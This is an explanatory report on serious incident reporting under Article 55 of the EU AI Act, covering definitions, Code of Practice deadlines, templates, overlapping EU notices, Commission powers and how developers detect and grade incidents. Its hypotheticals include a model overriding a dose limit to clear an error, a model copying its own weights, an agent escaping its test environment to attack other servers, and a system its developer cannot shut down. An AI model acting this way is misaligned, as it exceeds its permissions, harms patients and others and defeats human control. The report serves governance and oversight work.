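# AI incident response and serious incident reporting under Article 55 of the EU AI Act

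## What Article 55 requires and what the terms mean

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Much of it covers products that use AI in sensitive settings, such as recruitment software and medical devices. Another part covers the large models that many of these products run on, and Article 55 sets the duties of companies that provide the most capable models. These companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and misuse, and, under Article 55(1)(c), report serious incidents.

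### The duty to track, document and report

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models, a provider must "track, document, and report relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures. It must report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Companies based outside the EU have the same duty.

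Tracking, documenting and reporting incidents are separate tasks. To track incidents, a company needs a way to learn that something went wrong, often in a product that somebody else built and runs. To document them, it needs records of what the model produced and what followed, and reporting depends on both tracking and documentation. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary guide to compliance. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who led the drafting of its safety chapter, point out that a company cannot do this work only in retrospect, because by the time it learns of an incident, the relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented". For example, a company that deletes its logs after a month cannot use them in June to check what its model wrote in March. They also state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company's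 lawyers to withhold it.

Article 55 does not specify how many days a company has to report a serious incident. The Code sets deadlines for companies that sign it, ranging from two to 15 days depending on the type of incident.

The first addressee, the AI Office, is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It has no separate legal existence. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, every reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission. The second addressee is a national competent authority. This is either a member state's market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale, or its notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify products. The AI Office receives every report, while a national authority receives only those where its involvement is appropriate.

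### The models in scope

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. The European Commission's working indicator is that the model was trained using more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and can generate language, images or video. Many models meet these criteria, but Article 55 applies only to a higher tier, the general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk".

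Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as one with systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

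A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can contest the presumption in the same notice by arguing that the model does not belong in the tier. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) gives a legal argument for why this must be possible. Advanced capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk, since a model with near-perfect safeguards might have them without posing that risk. If the Commission rejects the provider's argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, and if it accepts, they end only when it informs the provider. A provider still awaiting a decision should therefore assume that it already has to track and report incidents.

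Article 55 applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk even if they are open source. When another company adapts a model, the original developer usually stays responsible, because the Commission considers the adapting company a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute.

The scope is less clear for models that nobody outside the developer has used yet. Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The Commission reads "placed on the market" broadly to include some internal use, for instance where a company runs the model in a process that is essential to a service it sells. Under the Code of Practice, signatories track incidents throughout a model's life, including during development. An unreleased model that causes damage during a test may therefore be covered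 by the Code but not by the Act. This gap matters in practice because several of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 happened during testing.

### Models, systems and the four harms

A model is the trained network, and an AI system is the working product built around it, with an interface, instructions and connections to other software. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes the Act's statement that models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own".

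In a hypothetical case, a large developer trains a general-purpose model. A second company buys access to it, connects it to hospital prescribing software and sells the result as an assistant that fills in drug orders. The developer is the model provider, and the second company is the system provider. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a legislator might put duties on both companies because training fixes the model's capabilities, every system built on the model inherits them, and no single application reveals them all. If the model tends to invent doses, for example, each hospital will see only the errors in its own orders.

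Under Article 3(49), an AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving it, is serious if it results in one of four harms, whether directly or indirectly. The wording below is as of May 2026, before the July amendments. The comments draw on the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers a parallel duty on makers of high-risk AI systems. The Commission expressly excluded Article 55 reports from that guidance, so it is only an indication of how officials read the shared definition.

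- (a) "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health". The Commission would count an injury that puts someone in hospital or prolongs a stay there, and also serious psychological illness.
- (b) "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". Both adjectives have to apply. A blackout that ends when engineers restart the plant would probably fail the second, while the permanent loss of patient records would meet it.
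- (c) "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The word "serious" is missing here. The Commission nevertheless reads the clause narrowly, as covering infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as recruitment software that excludes candidates by ethnicity.
- (d) "serious harm to property or the environment". For property, the main question is whether the damaged thing can still serve its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

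The Act has no separate definition of "incident". The draft guidance uses the word for any unplanned deviation in how a system performs, even a misclassification or temporary downtime. Almost anything can be an incident on that reading, so only the harm determines which incidents are serious.

The malfunction can be an indirect cause of the harm, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. It is enough that the harm would probably not have occurred without the malfunction. The Commission would limit this to uses the system's maker intended and misuse the maker could reasonably foresee. That limit suits a diagnostic tool with one stated purpose much better than a model with thousands of uses.

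The definition of a serious incident does not quite match the duty to report one, because Article 3(49) covers incidents involving AI systems, whereas Article 55 binds providers of models. This causes little difficulty in the hospital case, because the assistant is a system, it injures a patient, and the model's output was an indirect cause, so the developer reports the incident.

Other cases are harder to classify. If a thief copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) from the developer's servers, no AI system has malfunctioned, and none of the four harms has occurred unless the theft itself counts as serious harm to property. If a model misbehaves inside its developer's own test environment, the question is whether an AI system was involved. The definition in Article 3(1) is broad enough that a model plus testing software probably qualifies, but only the Court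 of Justice of the European Union can settle the point with authority.

Samwald and colleagues avoid part of the problem by asking whether the involvement of the signatory's *model* led, directly or indirectly, to the harm. They also set a separate reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, which Article 3(49) does not list.

The mismatch has mattered somewhat less since the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. For a developer's own chatbot, one authority now oversees both the model and the system. This change doesn't cover the hospital assistant, because a second company built it.

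### Incident, hazard and near miss

Much of the debate about reporting concerns events that have not hurt anyone, and the terms for them come largely from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy states. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) divides events by whether harm has occurred. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. An AI hazard is an event or series of events that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". A near miss, an event that could have led to an incident, counts as a hazard.

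The hospital assistant shows how a hazard can lead to a near miss and then a serious incident. During testing, the developer finds that the model sometimes raises a dose limit to get past an error message when it has access to ordering software. This is a hazard, because no patient is involved. Months later, the assistant does the same on a ward and orders ten times the right dose, but a pharmacist stops the order, so this is a near miss. The following week, the assistant makes the same error and nobody checks the order. The patient receives the drug and spends two more weeks in hospital, which makes this a serious incident under Article 3(49)(a). If the patient had only felt sick for an afternoon, the OECD would still call it an incident, but probably not a serious one.

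Article 55 requires a report only once a serious incident has occurred. Gomez and colleagues (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared the EU Act with California's law on frontier models and found no duty to report near misses. The Code's glossary defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". This is narrower than the OECD's usage because the harm avoided must have been serious. Signatories consider near misses when they assess risk, and may have to include data on them when they report a later serious incident.

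Definitions of "incident" differ. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm", so the pharmacist's catch would already count as one. The meaning of a company's claim that it has had "no incidents" therefore depends on which definition it uses.

### The standing of the Code and the dates

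The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page describes the July 2025 Code of Practice as a voluntary tool. A provider may sign it and use it to show that it complies with Article 55. Providers that choose another route have the same statutory duty, but they must explain to the Commission why their own measures are adequate.

Signing the Code does not prove compliance with the Act either. The Code states in its first objective that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and in its glossary that the Act's definitions prevail wherever the two conflict. A signatory that reports the theft of the weights is keeping a commitment under the Code, but a company that has not signed could reasonably argue from the text of Article 3(49) that the Act never required a report.

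The duty to report serious incidents has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The AI Office promised to treat signatories to the Code of Practice as acting in good faith during that first year, even if they had not yet implemented every commitment. The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), and it can also impose fines. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

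### Three candidate triggers

People who accept that developers should report to an authority still disagree about what should trigger a report. The Act's present test is serious harm. A second option is unauthorised conduct or a security breach, whether or not harm follows, and a third is a near miss or the discovery that a model has a new and dangerous capability. The choice affects both what the authority learns and when. In the hospital case, a harm trigger would have produced one report, after the injury, about a patient and the causes of an overdose. A conduct trigger would have produced a report about a failure of access controls when the assistant first overrode a dose limit on the ward. A capability trigger could have given the AI Office the test result months before any hospital switched the assistant on, though neither the Office nor the developer would have known then whether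 the flaw would ever affect a patient.

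## How a serious incident is reported to the AI Office and national authorities

Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice contains most of the practical detail on reporting under the current harm trigger. It covers how a signatory finds out about incidents, what it tells the authorities and how soon, and how long it keeps the records. A company that has not signed the Code has to work out its own equivalents.

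### Finding out about an incident

In the hospital example, ward staff would learn of an overdose first. The company that sold the assistant might hear next, and the developer would find out only if somebody told it. Under Measure 9.1 of the Code, signatories use the monitoring they already carry out once a model is on the market to identify serious incidents. Samwald and colleagues also list outside sources to review: police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases.

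Signatories must also make it easier for others to report serious incidents by telling users, companies that adapt or build on the model, and other third parties about direct channels to the signatory, the AI Office or national authorities. The duty covers these channels only "if available", so a signatory without a channel could argue that it need not create one.

Every reporting deadline runs from the moment a company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident, so a company with a small monitoring team would learn of incidents later and have later deadlines. Signatories promise resources that match the severity of the incident and the model's part in it. This commitment gives them little guidance on how much monitoring to fund in advance, because they can't know how severe an incident is before they find it.

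### What a report contains

Measure 9.2 lists nine items of information. Seven of them go into the initial report:

- the start and end dates of the incident, or the best estimate of them;
- the harm, and the person or group that suffered it;
- the chain of events that led to it, directly or indirectly;
- the model involved;
- a description of the material that shows the model's involvement, such as logs;
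- what the signatory has done in response or intends to do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do, if anything.

The other two can wait for a later report. One is a root cause analysis, which covers the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. The other is any related pattern from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses.

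The division is practical because the developer in the hospital example could state within days that a patient received ten times the right dose, but might need weeks of testing to explain why the model raised the dose limit. Signatories report to the best of their knowledge and note in the report any items they do not yet have.

A signatory has to describe the evidence of its model's involvement but doesn't have to include it in the report, so an official who wants to read the logs has to ask for them. Signatories may redact a report only as far as other EU law requires, for instance to protect personal data. The AI Office has to treat the information as confidential under Article 78 of the Act.

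### Deadlines and record-keeping

Measure 9.3 sets four deadlines for the initial report. The right-hand column shows when each would fall for a company that becomes aware of its model's involvement on 1 March 2027.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 3 March |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days | 6 March |
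| Death of a person | 10 days | 11 March |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | 16 March |

A company has twice as long to report a death as a data theft, probably because attacks and infrastructure failures can spread while the authorities wait, whereas the cause of a death often takes time to establish.

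The Code's glossary does not define a "serious cybersecurity breach". It does define the exfiltration of weights, broadly, as access to or transfer of the weights from secure storage by an unauthorised actor "and/or" by the model itself. The definition would therefore cover an intruder who opens the files without copying them, and a model that copies its own weights to another server.

The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. It doesn't start when the incident happens, or when the signatory first reads about it in the news if nothing yet connects it to the model. Once aware of the involvement, the signatory has to report if it suspects a causal link between the model and the harm "with reasonable likelihood", without waiting for its engineers to confirm the cause.

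The deadlines appear to run through weekends, because Measure 9.3 counts in "days" while Measure 1.4, on sending risk frameworks to the AI Office, counts in "business days". Signatories may miss a deadline only "in exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define. Small and medium-sized firms may be exempt from some reporting commitments, although few companies of that size train models large enough to fall under Article 55.

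A hypothetical breach shows how the reporting dates are calculated. On 20 February 2027, criminals use a signatory's model to write code, attack a regional electricity company with it, and copy the company's customer records. The company's investigators trace the code to the model and tell the signatory on Monday 1 March.

- **6 March:** the signatory sends its initial report, five days after it became aware. This is a Saturday.
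- **3 April:** it sends its first update. For an unresolved incident, updates are due at least every four weeks after the initial report.
- **1 May:** it sends a second update.
- **10 May:** it resolves the incident, so no third update is due.
- **9 July:** it sends the final report, with all nine items, 60 days after resolving the incident.

These are the latest dates allowed. If the signatory sent its initial report on 4 March, the first update would be due on 1 April.

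An incident counts as resolved only once the signatory has taken corrective measures to put the harm right, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risk. Closing the criminals' accounts on 2 March would have stopped this group but not resolved the incident, because others could still use the model in the same way. The signatory itself decides when an incident is resolved. It has little to gain from declaring this too early, because the declaration starts the 60-day deadline for delivering a full root cause analysis.

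Suppose the attackers also destroyed the control equipment of several substations beyond repair, and the signatory learned this on 1 March too. It would have to report the disruption by 3 March and could sensibly cover the theft of records in the same document. Updates would then be due by 31 March and 28 April. The final report would still be due by 9 July, because that date depends only on when the incident is over.

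The Code is less clear if the signatory learns about the substations only on 4 March. On a literal reading, the two days run from when the signatory knew its model was involved in the incident, so the deadline passed on 3 March, before the signatory could have met it. The more sensible reading counts the two days from the new information, which would give 6 March, the same day the report on the breach is due. A signatory that misses the literal deadline could also rely on the exception for exceptional circumstances.

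If the same group attacks several more companies within the reporting period, the signatory may include those attacks in its reports on the first attack, as long as it meets the deadlines for the first attack.

Under Measure 9.4, signatories keep the documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. A signatory would have to keep a January 2027 log gathered while investigating the attack until at least 20 February 2032, and the final report of 9 July 2027 until at least 9 July 2032. The measure covers information that a signatory gathers under Commitment 9, so it does not oblige a company to store every conversation for five years in case one later matters. Other EU law, such as data protection rules, may also limit what a company can keep.

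### The Commission's template

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), the form's fields follow Commitment 9 and providers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c). MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reported that the Commission issued the form in PDF and Word formats and expected it to make reporting more consistent and transparent.

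*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, notes that the form has no field for the status of the report (initial, intermediate or final), although one would expect it because the deadlines come in stages. The hypothetical breach would produce four documents about the same event, so a provider would do well to state each report's stage and the date of the previous one.

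The Commission also repeats the Code's position that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to data-breach notices under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which do not automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. That caution seems right, because officials should not treat a report as a confession but can still act on the facts in it. For example, they could well open an investigation if a report describes a safeguard the company knew was broken.

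### Providers that have not signed the Code

A company that has not signed the Code has the same duty to report but no deadline in days. It should set its own time limits before an incident occurs, record the reasons for them, and be ready to defend them to the Commission. It would struggle to defend limits much longer than the Code's, because the Act itself sets similar ones in Article 73, which gives makers of high-risk AI systems two, ten or 15 days depending on the harm.

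Suppose a non-signatory learns on 1 March that its model probably contributed to a death, and reports on 29 March. Taking 28 days breaks no numerical limit, but a signatory would have had ten. The provider might have a good explanation, such as another company refusing to release the only records. Waiting for a complete root cause analysis would be a poor one, because the Code shows that a provider can send the basic facts first.

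It is also less clear what a company that hasn't signed the Code must report. *Chapter 5* of the Act, which contains the rules for general-purpose models, requires providers to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" but doesn't list what that includes. The Commission's template is the obvious way to avoid a dispute about what was relevant, even for a company that rejects the rest of the Code.

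### When national authorities are also told

Under Article 55, providers report to national authorities "as appropriate"; the Code says "as applicable". Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says providers should report to the Commission "and national competent authorities", without qualification. A recital can guide how a court reads an article but cannot create a duty on its own, so the qualified wording of Article 55 prevails.

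Neither phrase specifies who decides what is appropriate, or which country's authority should receive the report. This isn't a problem for the attack on the electricity company if all its customers live in one country. If they live in three, the provider could plausibly notify one authority, notify all three, or leave the matter to the AI Office.

It makes sense for a developer to tell a national authority about an incident whenever that authority could act on the information. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act as amended in July 2026. Under Article 88, only the Commission enforces the duties of model providers, so a national authority cannot penalise a late Article 55 report. But under Article 79, it can investigate an AI system on its own market and order the system's maker to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working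 days at most. In the hospital case, the authority in the hospital's country could have the assistant taken out of use, so the developer should send it the report. If weights were stolen from servers in the United States, no national authority in Europe would have an obvious task.

An authority that the provider does not notify may still obtain the information later. If it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can make a reasoned request to the AI Office under Article 75(3). The AI Office must answer within 30 days, but an assistant that is overdosing patients could harm more of them in that time.

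### High-risk systems and the Article 73 route

The company that sold the hospital assistant may have its own reporting duty under Article 73, which applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. These systems include AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts (listed in Annex I), and AI for sensitive purposes such as recruitment (listed in Annex III). Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that these providers report to national market surveillance authorities. Article 73 specifies the authority in the country where the incident occurred. The reporting deadlines are two days for critical infrastructure disruptions and widespread infringements of EU law, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. Article 73 sets no separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches.

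The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the wording of Article 73 alone but changed the destination of some reports. Under the new Article 75(1a), a provider of a high-risk system reports to the AI Office instead if that system falls under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. This covers two situations:

- The same company, or the same corporate group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it. There are exceptions for Annex I products, for critical infrastructure, for the administration of justice, and for certain systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide.
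- The system is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model.

For example, a developer that sells a recruitment assistant built on its own model would report to the AI Office. If it sold a system for managing an electricity grid, it would report to a national authority, because critical infrastructure is an exception. Reports on the hospital assistant would also go to a national authority.

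After receiving such a report, the AI Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the harm occurred. If a Californian developer has its representative in Dublin and its recruitment assistant excludes applicants in Lisbon, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority, but Article 75(1a) does not require it to inform Portugal. If the assistant's model is one with systemic risk, the developer must also report on the model under Article 55, because Article 75(1a) does not merge the two duties.

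Reporting under Article 73 is largely theoretical for now. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* told companies to prepare for the article to apply from August 2026, and it does formally apply. But the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see how any system could have the high-risk status that triggers Article 73.

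Article 111(2) of the amended Act applies the Act to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes significantly could therefore stay outside Article 73 permanently. If its maker intended it for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

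The delay matters for Article 55 because the two duties complement each other. If the hospital assistant injures a patient in spring 2027, the AI Act requires a report from the model's developer, which may not know about the injury, but not from the company that sold the assistant, which probably does. Medical-device law may require that company to report the injury to a different authority, but the company would not have to mention the model.

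### Other EU notices about the same event

Several other EU laws can require notices about the same event, mostly from different companies. Suppose the attackers reached the electricity company through an unknown flaw in its remote-access software and then used the same flaw to disable a bank's payment service. The table gives the main time limits under the GDPR, the NIS2 Directive on the cybersecurity of important organisations, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for the financial sector, and the Cyber Resilience Act for digital products.

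| Law | Who reports in the example | Event that counts | First notice | Later notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The electricity company, as controller of the customer records | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after awareness, where feasible | Further details in phases; also a message to the people affected if the risk to them is high |
| NIS2, Article 23 | The electricity company, as operator of an essential service | Significant incident | 24 hours after awareness | Fuller notice at 72 hours; final report one month after that |
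| DORA, Article 19 | The bank | Major incident in its information technology | 4 hours after classing the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after awareness | 72 hours after the first notice; final report one month after the latest interim report |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | The maker of the remote-access software | Actively exploited flaw, or severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours after awareness | Fuller notice at 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available for a flaw, or one month after the fuller notice for an incident |

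The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026. The table shows the time limits in the original legislation. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending the GDPR limit to 96 hours and creating a single entry point for several of these notices.

All four laws set the deadline for the first notice in hours, whereas the Code allows five days for a breach. Cybersecurity, data protection and banking authorities would probably know about this attack before the AI Office. But they might not learn that a general-purpose model had written the code, because the companies that report to them may not know. A notice under one of these laws does not replace an Article 55 report, which is the only report in the example that the model's provider has to send.

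In a different case, the provider could also have to file some of the other reports. If the thieves had taken its own users' conversations, it would have to notify a data protection authority under the GDPR within 72 hours. Its lawyers would then be preparing that notice and the five-day report to the AI Office about the same intrusion, so the facts in the two should agree.

### Channels for downstream companies, the public and whistleblowers

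Authorities can also learn of an incident from a downstream provider, meaning a company that builds a system on somebody else's model. Article 89 gives downstream providers the right to complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has infringed the Act. The complaint must identify the provider's point of contact, the facts, the provisions concerned and the reasons for suspecting an infringement. The hospital assistant's maker could use this route if it had told the developer about an overdose and the developer never reported it. To make the overdose known without alleging an infringement, it could use any reporting channel that the developer had pointed it to under Measure 9.1.

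Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement can separately complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. For systems under its exclusive supervision, the AI Office can act on such a complaint and may use its powers before opening a formal investigation.

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has decided not to report an incident. Article 87 extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the AI Act, and it has applied since 2 August 2026. Because this protection is tied to infringements, an engineer who reveals that the company concealed a death is better protected than one who reveals an alarming test result that no rule required the company to disclose.

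The Code is broader on this point but less firm. Measure 8.3 lists non-retaliation by signatories as an example of an indicator of a healthy risk culture, not as a firm promise. It covers anyone who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks and has reasonable grounds to believe it, even if no infringement is involved.

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* said in an accompanying statement in July 2025 that existing legal protections for whistleblowers were limited. They recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office that would allow anonymous communication and give whistleblowers the same rights as national channels do, including on response times. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool that accepts anonymous reports.

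### What the Commission can do after a report

Articles 88 to 94, which govern the supervision of model providers, set no deadline for the AI Office to respond to an incident report and do not require it to publish the report. The Office can file the report without taking any action. If it decides to act, it has several powers, and before using most of them it may hold a formal conversation with the provider, which the Act calls a structured dialogue.

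The usual next step is a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can demand the documentation the provider drew up under Article 55 and any further information it needs to assess compliance. In the invented breach, an official would use this request to obtain the logs that the initial report only described. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a time limit, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

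If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the board of member state representatives. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model and can request access to it, including its source code, through programming interfaces or other technical means. In our example, the experts might test whether the model still writes the same attack code after the provider's correction.

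Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the provider to reduce risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This second power does not expressly depend on an evaluation, which could matter in an emergency.

Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the general duties of all model providers, but it does not mention Article 55. On a strict reading, the Commission therefore cannot use this power to order a company to file an overdue incident report or fix its reporting process. This probably matters little in practice, because the Commission can still demand the missing facts under Article 91 and fine the company for the original failure.

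Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €200 million. The Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently infringed the Act, failed to comply with a request for information or measures, or refused access to the model. Before imposing a fine, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

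The rules on fines give a company only a modest reason to report an infringement. When an authority fines the maker of an AI system under Article 99, it has to consider how authorities learned of the infringement and whether the company reported it. Article 101, which covers fines for model providers, has no equivalent requirement. It refers to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, to proportionality, and to the provider's commitments, including any made under a code of practice. The Commission could still treat a prompt report as a mitigating factor, but the article does not require it to.

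The AI Office has stronger investigative powers over systems than over models. In July 2026, the European Union gave it powers to inspect companies whose systems it exclusively supervises, such as a developer's own chatbot. During an inspection, it can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal offices. It can also order the company to preserve data and impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that the company resists. Articles 91 to 93, which cover models, contain no comparable inspection power. Officials could therefore search a developer's EU offices after an incident involving its own chatbot, but if the same model failed inside the hospital assistant, they would have to start by writing to the developer for the records.

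## How developers detect, grade and contain an incident

Officials who request a developer's records can get only what its staff noticed and kept at the time. Much of the work of noticing and recording incidents follows the routine that companies already use for computer intrusions. The usual American reference is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Special Publication 800-61, whose third revision, of April 2025, divides the work into six functions. Governing, identifying what needs protection and protecting it happen before an incident. Detecting, responding and recovering deal with the incident itself, and the team uses what it learns to improve its preparation. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has published a response framework specifically for AI systems.

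OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the public summary of its safety framework under the Code of Practice, describes one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents. Simple cases, such as dangerous advice from a chatbot or a stolen laptop, fall under one plan. An AI agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's servers falls under both, so someone has to decide which team leads.

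Suppose the developer of the hospital assistant's model learns on 1 March 2027 that a patient received ten times the right dose.

### Noticing the fault

The developer learns of the incident through a support ticket from the company that sells the assistant. OpenAI's detection channels include support tickets, automated monitoring, employees, regulators, the press and reviews of activity on and off its platform.

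Automated monitoring would probably have missed the overdose. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which fast classifiers (models that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable) screen prompts and answers in real time, slower ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flag, and periodic checks of stored logs look for failures the real-time screening missed. These tools mostly look for harmful or prohibited content, and a drug order with an extra zero looks much like any other.

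Sidhu and colleagues also cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Many of those incidents were probably outages or slow service, so the share could be quite different for incidents of harmful behaviour.

Developers are trying other signals. Researchers at OpenAI had models search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood worsened, then judge whether ChatGPT had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain a problem. This method could help with a chatbot but would do little for an assistant that mostly exchanges data with ordering software.

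Employees may also notice a fault before customers do. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells managers to escalate concerns promptly and promises to protect staff who raise them in good faith.

### Finding out whether the fault is real

Triage means deciding whether a signal is a real incident and how urgently to treat it. In ordinary cybersecurity, an analyst can often confirm a flaw by repeating the attack, because the same input to the same program usually gives the same result. This is harder with a language model because its output is normally partly random, so it can make a mistake once and then answer correctly many times in a row.

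Suppose the model wrongly raises the dose limit in one of every 200 orders that produce an error message. An engineer who repeats the order 20 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, since 0.995^20 is roughly 0.90. She would need about 600 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 200. Hospitals that generate 2,000 such orders a day would receive about ten wrong ones, so closing the ticket because the team cannot reproduce the fault could be a serious mistake.

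The team also has to work out where the fault lies. The model may have learned the wrong behavior in training, the assistant's maker may have given it poor instructions, or the ordering software may let it change limits that only a pharmacist should change. Engineers can read the instructions and the software, but they can't find learned behavior by reading code. To test for it, they can run the same orders through a different model, and run the same model in a different product. If the error occurs in the other product but not with the other model, the model developer's other customers probably have the problem too.

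### How developers can set thresholds

Staff use an incident's grade to decide how fast to act and whom to alert. The grade normally depends on how bad the harm is, how many people it affects, whether anyone can undo it, whether it is still spreading, and how confident the team is about the cause. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI field has no standard classification of incidents, so one developer may grade an incident "severe" that another would grade "moderate". OpenAI's framework mentions procedures for determining severity but does not list the grades.

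Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) offer the most detailed public proposal for grading incidents in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They focus on when a national incident needs an international response, but a developer has to answer most of the same questions. They compared the EU Act, the Code of Practice, California's law on frontier models (SB 53) and rules from other industries, and reduced 27 possible considerations to eight criteria. An assessor applies the criteria in order and classifies each incident as "escalate", "alert" or "discard".

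| Criterion | What follows |
|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | If not, discard. If the evidence is weak, keep the case open and investigate |
| 2. Is the AI system in scope? | Continue. The proposal excludes no domains |
| 3. Does an immediate trigger apply? | If so, escalate without waiting for harm |
| 4. Is the incident part of a pattern? | If so, assess the related incidents together |
| 5. Has harm occurred, and is it severe? | Escalate at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale |
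| 6. Does containing the spread, or responding to it, need international help? | Escalate or alert, depending on the spread |
| 7. Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries? | If so, escalate |
| 8. Did a near miss expose a weakness that other systems may share? | If the harm avoided would have been severe, alert. Otherwise discard |

Three events trigger escalation immediately:

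- An AI system has given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Somebody has taken the weights of a model that could significantly help people cause harm, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained.
- The developer cannot confirm that it is able to intervene in, correct or shut down a system.

Acting early matters because a developer may see one of these events but never see the harm it causes elsewhere. Gomez and colleagues borrow the idea from international health rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

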